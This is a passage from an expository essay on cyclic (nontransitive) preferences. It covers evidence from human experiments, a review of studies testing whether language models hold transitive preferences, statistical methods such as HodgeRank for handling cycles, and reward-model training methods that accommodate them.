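All of these analyses depend on assumptions about noise. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) try to make fewer assumptions by looking at how long people take to choose. People usually choose more slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when noise is most likely to reverse their choice.

Suppose that each time someone compares x and y, they feel a momentary strength of preference S, which is the real strength v(x,y) plus noise that averages zero. They choose x if S is positive and y if it is negative, and the further S is from zero, the faster they choose. They therefore choose x within t seconds exactly when S is above some level s, and y within t seconds exactly when S is below −s.

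Now suppose that, whatever deadline we pick, the person chose x at least as often as y before it. Then S is above s at least as often as it is below −s, for every s. The average of S is

∫₀^∞ P(S > s) ds − ∫₀^∞ P(S < −s) ds,

so it can't be negative. Since the noise averages zero, v(x,y) can't be negative either, and the person must like x at least as much as y. If x was strictly ahead at some deadline, the person strictly prefers x. This argument doesn't require the noise to be symmetrical or the same for every pair.

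It also covers mixtures of orderings, as long as each ordering comes from scores and a bigger gap in scores means a faster choice. For example, Jim's adviser has one set of scores for the meeting places on Mondays and another on Fridays. On any day, the strength of her preference between two places is the difference between their scores that day. Averaged over the week, it is the difference between their average scores, so her average preferences can't form a cycle.

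Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, Kalenscher's, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. Often the response times didn't reveal a preference for every pair in a possible cycle. When they did, the preferences were cyclic 19% of the time for the average person in the first experiment and 14% in the second. Individual rates ranged from 2% to 40% in the first experiment and from 0% to 50% in the second.

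The paper calls this conclusive evidence of nontransitive preferences, which seems too strong. The proof is about a person's true choice probabilities and response times, and 20 choices per pair give only a rough estimate of these. In one of the paper's own examples, a person in the scanner made these choices:

- a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425, 65% of the time
- a 38% chance of $425 over a 35% chance of $450, 90% of the time
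- a 35% chance of $450 over a 41% chance of $400, 60% of the time

The last preference, which completes the cycle, is based on about 12 choices against 8. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would give 12 or more heads about a quarter of the time. The response times add some information, but the result would be more convincing with many more repetitions.

This cycle also runs opposite to Tversky's. The person takes the likelier win when the gambles differ a little and the bigger prize when they differ a lot. Ranyard and colleagues analysed the same experiment, and every cycle their model described ran in Tversky's direction. The two methods may detect cycles in different people, or one of them may misclassify noise as preference.

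The assumption about speed could also fail. Choices in the scanner took only 1.5 seconds on average. If people sometimes make quick mistakes, for example because a large prize catches their eye, those mistakes will look like strong preferences.

### When choices and prices disagree

Preference reversals, like those of the casino gamblers, are much easier to produce than cyclic choices, but Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced only about a tenth of the reversals to cycles.

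Researchers separated cycles from pricing errors by adding a sum of money to the choices. Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot but prices the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. The person then chooses between $4 and each bet. If they take the long shot over $4, and $4 over the safer bet, their three choices form a cycle, regardless of the prices they gave. If they take $4 over the long shot, their price of $5 was too high. If they take the safer bet over $4, their price of $3 was too low.

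In about two thirds of preference reversals, the only problem was that people had priced the long shot too high. About a tenth were cycles, and some of those may have been mistakes.

The economists Loomes, Starmer and Sugden had suggested that some reversals might be real cycles caused by regret, and they looked for such cycles in choices alone. They found them, but Sopher and Gigliotti repeated the experiments in 1993 and could explain the results by transitive preferences and random errors. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this explanation needed error rates of more than 25%, which is high for simple choices. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, this happened again when Butler and Pogrebna reported cycles in 2018 and Birnbaum argued that changing preferences and errors could account for them.

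### How common are stable cycles?

A reasonable guess is that between 5% and 25% of people repeatedly make cyclic choices when offered gambles like Tversky's. The lower figure comes from Regenwetter's experiment, in which one of 18 students failed the test. The higher figure is the share of people in Ranyard's analysis whose fitted choices violated both conditions. The range is wide partly because researchers disagree about what should count as a cycle, and partly because experiments with similar gambles gave different results. Using a Bayesian analysis, Ranyard's group found cycles in about half of Kalenscher's participants but in only four of Regenwetter's 18 students.

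We can't infer from these figures how often people have cyclic preferences in general, because the experimenters chose the gambles to produce cycles. Cycles seem to appear mainly when each option is better than the next in one way and worse in another, when the steps between options are small, and when one of the differences is hard to judge. Even changing the size of the steps halved the number of people who met Tversky's criterion. Cycles almost disappeared when people chose between gambles with sandwiches and films as prizes.

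There is also little evidence that many real people would, like Mr. S., keep their cyclic preferences after noticing them. Most of Tversky's subjects told him that people are and should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that their own choices weren't. He also cited a 1965 study by MacCrimmon, in which business executives tended to change their intransitive choices when shown them.

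## Do language models have cyclic preferences?

A researcher can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, in a fresh conversation each time, so the model can't remember its earlier answers. In experiments of this kind, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025, *Utility Engineering*) found that more capable models have more coherent preferences, and that the largest produce almost no cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*) found significant intransitivity in all seven models they tested. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers tested different conditions on different kinds of options.

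### Choices that fit a utility function

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, in both orders, and required them to answer "A" or "B". They then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and chose these numbers to fit each model's choices as closely as possible:

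P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)).

This general version of Thurstone's model fitted a language model's preferences better the higher the language model scored on MMLU, a standard exam for such models. Mazeika and colleagues also drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. The estimate was below 1% for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were made by coin toss.

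That still allows many cycles, since 500 outcomes form more than 20 million sets of three. The choice of outcomes also matters, because a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact are easy to rank. Tversky's point that cycles rarely appear unless the experimenter looks for them may apply here too.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, got similar results with seven newer models. Their options were US policies and saving various numbers of animals, people of different religions, and people from different countries. For each model and type of option, they set aside 5% of the pairs and fitted a utility function to the choices on the rest. The function predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 cases. They also report that the models passed transitivity checks. But many of these choices were easy too,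 because saving 60 people usually beats saving one. Accuracy was lowest for policies, which don't come in larger and smaller amounts.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) come closest to testing frontier models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They asked twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation. Every model was averse to risk, though some much more than others, and their choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. This test is more relevant to Mr. S. because each investment has two attributes that the model must trade off.

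### How a good ranking can hide cycles

None of these figures rules out cyclic preferences. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the ranking A, B, C still predicts two of its three answers. With more options, a ranking can predict a much larger share of the answers, even though it cannot represent any of the cycles.

Suppose a model compares 50 gambles like Tversky's, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. The model chooses the bigger prize when two gambles are neighbours and the better chance of winning otherwise. Only 49 of the 1,225 pairs are neighbours, so ranking the gambles by the chance of winning predicts 96% of the model's choices. Only 48 of the 19,600 sets of three gambles, about 0.2%, form a cycle.

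Every gamble belongs to a cycle, so whichever one this model gets, it prefers another. The model still scores as more coherent than most of the real ones on both measures. A researcher who compared random pairs would rarely see the cycles, because few random pairs are neighbours.

### Sacrifices, jokes, cities and isotopes

Chawla and colleagues gave their models narrower sets of options, with 50 items in each of four tasks. From each pair, the models picked the person a runaway car should hit, the funnier joke, the US city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair many times, in four wordings and both orders, with random letters labeling the options.

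One of their examples comes from GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues' main test measures how far each set of three options falls short of strong stochastic transitivity, rather than counting cycles. For example, if a model picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 75% of the time, the shortfall is 5 percentage points. They averaged the shortfall over all sets of three and compared it with simulations of an agent whose choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two options' scores. Such an agent also shows some shortfall, because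 its probabilities can only be estimated from its choices.

The models' shortfalls were too large to be sampling error. To check that the shortfalls didn't come from mixing different prompts, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test for each combination of wording and order. The excess over the simulations was statistically significant in all 27 model-task pairs they report, ranging from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on sacrifices. With so many repetitions, even a tiny excess can be significant. The simulations are also only approximate, because they use the gap between two options' average win rates in place of the gap between their scores.

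### Why both results can be right

Thurstone models are guaranteed to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity only if every option has the same spread, although Chawla and colleagues write that all of them do. In the example of the reliable and erratic restaurants, the condition fails by 18 points even though nobody has cyclic preferences. The shortfalls are therefore evidence against the Bradley-Terry model but not, by themselves, against the model that Mazeika and colleagues used.

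A cycle in a model's majority choices would count against both. The sacrifice example is such a cycle, but it is one of 19,600 sets of three, and Chawla and colleagues don't report how often majority choices formed cycles. Such cycles might be as rare as in the earlier study.

The results of the two studies also partly agree on scale. OLMo 3 7B, the smallest model that Chawla and colleagues tested, had the largest excess on all four tasks, and Gemma 4 31B had a smaller excess than its predecessor, Gemma 3 12B, on all four. There are exceptions, such as Qwen 3.6 35B, which did worse on sacrifices than the smaller and older Qwen 2.5 14B.

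### Does a model have several orderings?

Chawla and colleagues think that a language model may contain several transitive orderings. Companies train these models on text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then on feedback from many annotators. A model might draw on different people's views from one answer to the next, just as Jim's adviser ranked the meeting places differently from day to day.

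Their statistical model works in three steps. For each question, the language model first picks ordering k with probability πₖ. It then tosses a fair coin to decide its answer with probability αₖ, because models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases or say that they are choosing at random. Otherwise, it follows the Bradley-Terry scores θ for that ordering. The chance of choosing i over j is therefore

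Σₖ πₖ · [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))].

Jim's adviser needed three rankings to produce a cycle, but two noisy rankings are enough if one is firmer than the other. Suppose a model weakly ranks the options C, B, A 60% of the time, with scores one unit apart, and firmly ranks them A, B, C the other 40%, with scores four units apart.

| Comparison | Weak ordering (60%) | Firm ordering (40%) | Overall |
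| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 27% | 98% | 55% |
| B over C | 27% | 98% | 55% |
| C over A | 88% | 0% | 53% |

The firm ordering determines the overall preference between neighbouring options, but not between A and C. It already produces near-certain choices between neighbours, so its preference between A and C can be only slightly stronger, while the weak ordering's preference becomes much stronger.

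Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five orderings and estimated their effective number, which gives less weight to orderings that a model rarely uses. Two orderings count as 2 if the model uses them equally often, but as about 1.4 if one accounts for 90% of its answers.

| Model | Sacrifices | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
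| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

(An asterisk marks an estimate that the fitting procedure didn't settle on reliably.)

The best evidence for several orderings is that they help predict a language model's answers. Chawla and colleagues removed all of a model's answers about some pairs and fitted the mixture to the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the missing answers at least as well as a single ordering did, and it was clearly better on many of the sacrifices and half-lives. A mixture with too many free parameters would usually predict new pairs worse.

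But the mixture can't explain all the violations. In eight cases the procedure found only one ordering, and a single ordering of this kind always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, with or without the coin tosses. Yet the models violated that condition in all eight. For example, OLMo 3 7B had one ordering of the half-lives and an excess shortfall of 7.7 points, the fifth largest of the 27. Whatever caused the violations in these eight cases could also explain some of the others.

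Estimates near 5 are also hard to interpret because 5 was the maximum. When Chawla and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data, it became less accurate with five orderings.

They mention two alternatives that they didn't test. A model may compare options on several attributes, or the noise in its answers may be correlated. The first seems quite plausible for the sacrifices, since the people differ in age, sex, occupation and whether they are crossing legally. A model that gave more weight to occupation in one comparison and to age in another could produce a cycle for the same kind of reason as Mr. S.

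Choice frequencies may not be enough to decide between these explanations. Each question starts a new conversation, so a model that draws a new ordering for every answer can produce the same frequencies as one with a fixed cycle and frequent errors, as Jim's adviser did.

### Cycles about facts

The results for cities and isotopes are useful because the questions have right answers. If a model's answers imply that Denver is larger than Detroit, Detroit is larger than Louisville, and Louisville is larger than Denver, at least one answer is wrong.

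Denver is the 19th largest US city. DeepSeek-R1 14B seems to rank it third of the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the one it uses most. Qwen 2.5 14B is similarly inconsistent about Louisville. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion because the errors concentrate on particular cities.

They interpret the moral results differently, as evidence that a model holds several systems of values. The human data give this some support, since about 59% of the choices fit an ordering that protects children and pregnant women and 26% fit one that protects doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first. But Gemma 3 12B's two main orderings resemble neither, and the same statistical pattern appears when a model's answers about Denver are merely confused. Finding several orderings is therefore weak evidence of several sets of values, unless the orderings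 also make sense as values.

### Tversky's gambles again

A mixture of this kind must satisfy the triangle inequality, so a clear violation would rule out such a mixture. Chawla and colleagues don't report this test, but Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober had applied it to older models in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025). They tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on three sets of Tversky's gambles and two sets from Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober's experiment. They described the gambles in six formats and collected 60,000 choices.

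For each model, set and format, they compared the mixture of orderings and weak stochastic transitivity separately with a hypothesis that allows any choice probabilities. They found substantial evidence against the mixture in 10 of 300 comparisons, and against weak stochastic transitivity in 1 of another 300. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for 7 of these 11 failures. All 11 came from versions that Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions, and none from the base models, which Meta had trained only to continue text.

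A language model can pass this test without understanding the gambles, so the results don't show that base models are more rational. Song and colleagues pooled the answers from both orders of each pair, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would seem to choose each gamble half the time. Someone tossing a coin would have the same choice probabilities, which easily satisfy every triangle inequality. The Bayesian test would count these probabilities as strong evidence for the mixture, because the mixture allows so few choice probabilities.

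### When the preferences belong to someone else

Some apparent cycles are about other people's preferences. Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* had four small models recommend films. They violated transitivity at rates of 5% to 13%. They violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives much more often, at rates of 30% to 59%. This axiom says that adding an option shouldn't change the choice between the others.

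*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* also concerns a user's preferences. Inconsistencies in the model's judgments show a problem with how it represents the user, but we can't infer from them whether the model itself has cyclic preferences.

According to Chawla and colleagues, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that language models have non-transitive preferences when they judge other models' answers, so the ranking of the judged models depends on which one serves as the baseline. Our ranking of Mr. S.'s jobs likewise depended on the benchmark we compared them with.

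### Order, wording, sampling and role

A model that always picks the first option will produce a cycle if the researcher asks about A and B, then B and C, then C and A. Asking about each pair in both orders makes the model look indifferent instead. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to a different position can change how strongly a model favours it, but this changes the model's choice only when it is close to indifferent. Adding a third, clearly worse investment had a similar effect. A model's ranking can therefore stay the same while the strength of its preferences varies, which matters for anyone who wants to measure that strength.

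Pooling answers to different wordings can create a cycle, just as pooling the adviser's answers from different days did. Even small changes can matter. Six of the 11 failures that Song and colleagues found with gambles occurred when the chance was written as a percentage and the prize with a dollar sign. But Mazeika and colleagues got similar utilities for GPT-4o when they translated or reworded the questions. Chawla and colleagues found violations within each wording and order, so differences in wording or order can't explain those violations.

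**Sampling.** A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a logit, and then picks one at random, with higher scores more likely. If it must answer with a single token, then

P(A) / P(B) = e^((logit of A − logit of B) / τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Buchanan and Foster point out that this has the form of a standard economic model of choice. It looks like the Bradley-Terry model too, but the logits belong to the labels "A" and "B" in one particular question and can depend on everything in it, including the other option. So the formula gives a number to each pair, and nothing in it guarantees that the numbers come from a single score for each option.

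Changing the temperature makes the model's choices more or less lopsided, but the more likely answer stays the same. Random sampling can therefore produce a cycle when a researcher asks each question once, but not in the majority choices if the researcher asks often enough. This argument applies most directly to single-token answers. When a model writes out its reasoning first, different samples of reasoning may lead to different answers, which could be one way a mixture of orderings arises.

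Forcing a model to choose between options when it has no preference can produce cycles, as it can with people. Treating some answers as coin tosses helps only if the model breaks ties at random. If it always chooses the more familiar name or the longer description, its way of breaking ties will look like a preference.

**Role.** A model may answer differently as a comedian than as an economist. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) therefore proposes testing consistency within a single role, since it isn't clear that answers from different roles should agree. Yet Andrews also reports a study by Wen (2025) in which models became much less consistent in how they spent a budget when told to act as a specialist, such as a biotechnology expert. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 was almost perfectly consistent in similar tasks, but with only two goods to buy. With two goods, any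 cycle in such choices must include two choices that conflict directly, so this test couldn't find a cycle like Mr. S.'s, in which every pair of choices is consistent.

### Does reasoning help?

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied these conditions more often than models that didn't. But this result combines all four conditions, so the improvement may have been mostly in conditions other than transitivity. Buchanan and Foster found nearly perfect transitivity when models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first.

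Reasoning doesn't guarantee transitivity either. In Chawla and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 14B and OLMo 3 7B both reasoned before answering, and OLMo had the largest violations of any model tested.

### Which models do these results cover?

Most of the models are small or old. A model's size usually refers to how many parameters it has, which are the numbers it learns in training, so "8B" means 8 billion parameters.

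| Study | Models |
| --- | --- |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 models, from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o |
| Song and colleagues | Ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, from 7B to 70B |
| Upadhyay | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5-mini |
| Tak and colleagues | Several families, with the most detailed tests on Qwen3 4B |
| Zhou and Ackerman | DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus |
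| Buchanan and Foster | Twelve open-weight and proprietary models |
| Chawla and colleagues | Seven open-weight models, from 7B to 35B |

The evidence of widespread intransitivity comes from fairly small models, and the evidence of near-perfect transitivity in frontier models comes from choices between simple investments. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. We don't know whether options chosen to provoke cycles would produce them in the strongest models.

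### Do models act on these preferences?

Even a model with a consistent ranking may not act on it. Zhou and Ackerman asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese passages. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was near either the top or the bottom of the model's own ranking. A panel of three other language models then compared work done for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, without knowing which was which.

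Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. The effect wasn't significant in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models could do better work, though, because urging them to try hard improved it significantly in 25 of the 28 combinations. Overall, the work done under stronger urging won 76.8% of the time.

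When the imaginary sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' work became worse and won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor. So the models did respond to some outcomes, but not according to their own rankings.

This was a test of effort, and preferences may matter more for other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Cyclic preferences might likewise predict some behaviour but not others, so we shouldn't assume that a model whose answers to three questions form a cycle would also pay to trade its way around it.

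## What should someone eliciting preferences do with a cycle?

The right response to a cycle depends on what caused it. Slips and badly worded questions are the easiest causes to rule out, so a researcher should go back to the agent before fitting any models.

### Ask again, in both orders

The first step is to ask about each pair at least twice more, once in each order, with other questions in between. An agent that answers at random produces the same cycle in two rounds in a row only one time in 32.

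The order in which options are shown strongly affects language models' answers. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked ten models which of two summaries was more coherent. Depending on the model, the answer was the same in both orders for only 53% to 78% of pairs. Mistral 7B gave the same answer for 60% of pairs, yet 95% of its sets of five summaries contained no cycle. A model can therefore look transitive while its answers depend heavily on position. For example, a model that always picked the first option would produce a perfect ranking if the researcher always showed options in the order of some list.

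The agent should also be able to answer "no preference", because forced choices can create cycles. Suppose Mr. S. now says he has no preference between a and b. He might be indifferent, or he might be unable to compare them. Offering a little more money with one of the jobs helps distinguish the two. Someone who is indifferent will take the job with the extra money, but someone who can't compare the jobs may still be unable to choose, like the person torn between Rome and Paris. This test also helps identify people who say "no preference" to avoid a hard question. If Mr. S. can't compare a and b, his other two answers fit the ranking b, c, a. If he is indifferent, no utility function fits his answers, although they no longer form a cycle of strict preferences.

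### Check that the options stayed the same

Each option should mean the same thing in every comparison. Mr. S. might think of the committee work that comes with a full professorship when he compares it with job c, but not when he compares it with job b. Asking him to describe both jobs after each choice would reveal this, and the researcher could then add the committee work to the description and ask again. If the comparison changes the option, as it did for the polite guest, the researcher should ask whether the agent prefers one version to the other, and treat them as separate options only if the agent does.

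An agent's standard can also change from one comparison to the next. When Liu and colleagues had the models reason step by step before judging the summaries, all ten models' judgments became less transitive. For Llama 3 8B, the share of sets of five summaries without a cycle fell from 91% to 65%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the extra reasoning introduced different standards for different comparisons. A researcher can check this by asking the model which standard it used, or prevent it by naming one in the question. But naming a standard changes what the researcher measures, so someone who wants to know how an agent weighs coherence against brevity can't tell it to judge only coherence.

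### Offer all the options at once

Many real decisions are choices from a list, so the next step is to offer Mr. S. jobs a, b and c together. This can't remove the cycle, but it does show what he would do when all three are available, which his answers about pairs don't.

Removing the job he takes and asking him to choose again produces a whole ranking even if his preferences are cyclic. If he takes a first, he then takes b over c, and the ranking is a, b, c. If he takes b first, the ranking is b, c, a, and if he takes c first, it is c, a, b. A survey that only asks people to put options in order therefore can't detect a cycle.

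### Show the agent its cycle

If the cycle is still there, the researcher should show the agent its answers side by side and ask whether it wants to change any of them, without suggesting that one must be wrong, since the agent may want to stand by all three.

A revision reveals a preference if it corrects an answer that didn't express what the agent already wanted. For example, Mr. S. might realise that he twice dismissed a $500 difference although he cares about money. If the agent had no settled preference, the revision creates one, as when Gertrude decides for the first time that sweetness is what matters in ice cream. We can't tell from one revised answer which of these happened, but we can find out by asking further questions.

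If Mr. S. has corrected a mistake about small pay differences, the correction should carry over to jobs he hasn't seen yet, last until next week, and not depend on how the researcher presented the cycle. To test the last of these, the researcher can start with a over b for some people and with b over c for others. If people tend to reverse whichever answer they saw last, the interview probably produced the revision. It is also worth showing a language model some consistent answers and asking the same question. If it revises those just as often, it is probably treating the question as a hint that something is wrong.

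A created preference can still be useful. If Mr. S. has to accept a job tomorrow, his decision after seeing his cycle is a better guide than his first answers. But it isn't evidence of what he preferred last week, so the researcher should keep both sets of answers.

### Measure what a single score leaves out

A cycle can make scores useless or hardly matter. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method called HodgeRank to measure how much it matters. The method finds the scores whose differences come closest to the agent's strengths of preference, and treats the remainder as cyclic.

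For Mr. S., with the same strengths of preference as before, HodgeRank chooses the scores s that minimise

(s(a) − s(b) − 0.5)² + (s(b) − s(c) − 0.5)² + (s(c) − s(a) − 1)².

Because he has compared every pair equally often, the best scores are the averages we found earlier: −1/6 for a, 0 for b and 1/6 for c.

| Comparison | Strength | Score difference | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a over b | 1/2 | −1/6 | 2/3 |
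| b over c | 1/2 | −1/6 | 2/3 |
| c over a | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Sum of squares** | 3/2 | 1/6 | 4/3 |

The sums of squares for the two parts always add up to the total. Here the total is 3/2, and the scores account for 1/6, which is one ninth of it. Jiang and colleagues call the remaining share, eight ninths, the *cyclicity ratio*. The best-fitting scores rank the jobs c, b, a, which contradicts two of his three answers, so nobody should report those scores as his preferences.

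The ratio can also be tiny. When Jiang and colleagues applied the method to Netflix customers' ratings of six films, it was between 0.3% and 1.15%, depending on how they measured strength. Even then, the comparison between *Witness* and *October Sky* was unreliable. The two films had nearly the same score, and in two sets of three films the cyclic part was about four times the difference between them. Their order also changed with the measure of strength. Individual pairs are therefore worth checking as well as the overall ratio.

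The method needs strengths of preference. If a researcher knows only which option the agent chose in each pair and records every preference as 1, even an agent with perfectly transitive preferences over ten options will have a cyclicity ratio of 27%, because no scores can put every pair of options exactly 1 apart. With data like this, it is better to count circular triads. Choice frequencies can supply strengths as log odds, but Mr. S. always gives the same answers, so his log odds are infinite. For him, the researcher would have to use lotteries.

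With many options, the researcher may not be able to ask about every pair. Strengths can then add up correctly around every set of three that the agent has fully compared, but not around a longer loop. Jiang and colleagues give an example with a loop of six. HodgeRank separates these inconsistencies from those within sets of three, so the researcher can tell whether to recheck a few close comparisons or look for a problem across the whole set.

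### What to report instead

One option is to choose **the ranking that reverses the fewest answers**. Slater proposed this for one person's comparisons, and John Kemeny proposed a similar rule for combining several voters' rankings. For Mr. S. it gives a three-way tie, since the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b each reverse one answer. If we count stronger preferences more heavily, the first drops out, because it reverses his stronger preference for c over a. HodgeRank's ranking reverses two answers, so it isn't among the tied three.

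This approach assumes that the cycle came from mistakes. If every answer has the same chance of being wrong, and that chance is below one half, the ranking that reverses the fewest answers is most likely to have produced them. But if the cycle reflects the agent's real preferences, each reversal discards one of them. Finding the ranking can also be very slow when there are many options, whereas HodgeRank needs only a least-squares calculation.

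**One option is to keep only the comparisons that hold in every choice.** The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule of this kind in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. It counts x as better than y only if the agent never chooses y when x is available. Suppose Mr. S. takes a when all three jobs are on offer. He has never chosen b when he could have had a, or c when he could have had b, so the rule ranks a above b and b above c. But he chose c over a when only those two were on offer, and a over c when all three were, so the rule leaves a and c unranked. This rule suits someone like the tenant, whose preferences depend on the menu.

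The rule can't produce a cycle among a set of options if the agent has also chosen from all of them together. The agent must take one of them, and the rule then discards the comparison in which that option lost. If the agent has only answered questions about pairs, the rule discards no comparisons, so Mr. S.'s cycle remains.

In *The transitive core*, Nishimura (2018) proposes a rule for ranking pairs of options. It ranks x at least as high as y only if x does at least as well as y against every other option. More exactly, for every option z, if the agent finds z at least as good as x, he must also find z at least as good as y, and if he finds y at least as good as z, he must also find x at least as good as z. Job a fails this test against b because Mr. S. prefers c to a but not to b. The other two comparisons fail in the same way, so the rule leaves all three jobs unranked. If the deanship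 and the lectureship are added, the rule still ranks the deanship first and the lectureship last.

Nishimura's rule can also recover preferences that an agent didn't report. Suppose Luce's coffee drinker notices a difference only when it is more than half a cube of sugar, which is 50 places along the row of cups. The first two cups taste the same to him. But he prefers the first cup to the 52nd and is indifferent between the second and the 52nd, so the rule ranks the first above the second. Similar comparisons rank the other cups, so the rule recovers the whole ranking by sugar.

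Nishimura assumes that the agent has a transitive ranking and that mistakes have distorted its choices. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, similarly extract a transitive part from preferences over lotteries, but also require it to satisfy independence. A partial ranking is a cautious choice when nobody knows why a cycle arose. If Mr. S. stands by his cycle, the partial ranking omits some of his preferences but doesn't reverse any.

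If the agent switches between rankings, the researcher can report several rankings and how often the agent uses each, though no mixture of rankings fits Mr. S. This matters for language models because, as Chawla and colleagues point out, a user sees only one answer, which may come from any of the rankings. They also found that two models can disagree overall and still share a ranking. But how often the agent chooses each option may not reveal which rankings it uses. An agent that uses A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half chooses each option 50% of the time in every pair, and so does an agent that uses all six rankings equally often. To tell these agents apart, the researcher would have to look at each round of answers as a whole.

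One option is to **record a number for each pair**. This assumes that the cycle is a real preference and that the strengths of the preferences in it mean something. It keeps all of Mr. S.'s answers, and the numbers are enough to find the lottery over jobs to which he prefers nothing. However, ten options need 45 numbers, and none of them gives the value of an option by itself.

### Training language models on cyclic comparisons

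Companies that train language models on human judgments have to deal with inconsistent comparisons on a much larger scale. In the standard method, people (or other models) judge which of two responses to a prompt is better, and a developer fits a reward model to the judgments, usually a Bradley-Terry model. The developer then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the original model),

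where β controls how far the model may move. If we gave this method HodgeRank's scores for Mr. S. and set β close to zero, the trained model would always offer him c, although he prefers b.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces each response's single score with a list of numbers. In the simplest version of its General Preference Model, each response is a point on a circle, and the strength of preference for x over y is proportional to the sine of the angle from x to y. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next by the same amount. Larger versions add up several comparisons of this kind. The model processes each response only once, whereas a model that reads two responses together has to process every pair.

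Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial cycles built from a dataset that rates responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. No ranking can correctly predict more than two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle, so the Bradley-Terry models came close to the best a single score could do.

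The benefits for real training are less clear. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% for a small model and from 90.6% to 91.9% for a larger one. But each question has only two responses, so the test contains no cycles, and the gains may come from having a more flexible model.

Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of model to train a language model. They compared the results in 12 settings by how often the trained model's responses beat GPT-4 Turbo's, and the General Preference Model did better in all 12. But it also led to longer responses, which judges tend to favour, and after a correction for length it did better in only two.

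**Nash learning.** Munos and colleagues (2023) proposed another way to train on cyclic preferences, called Nash learning from human feedback. It uses a model that estimates how often one response would beat another, and looks for the language model π that does best against its strongest possible rival π′:

max over π, min over π′, of P(π's response beats π′'s response).

The solution wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. It is the same idea as the lottery over jobs, so when three responses form a cycle, the trained model gives each some of the time. In practice, developers approximate the solution through self-play. In each round, the model produces several responses to a prompt, a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others, and training makes the winners more likely.

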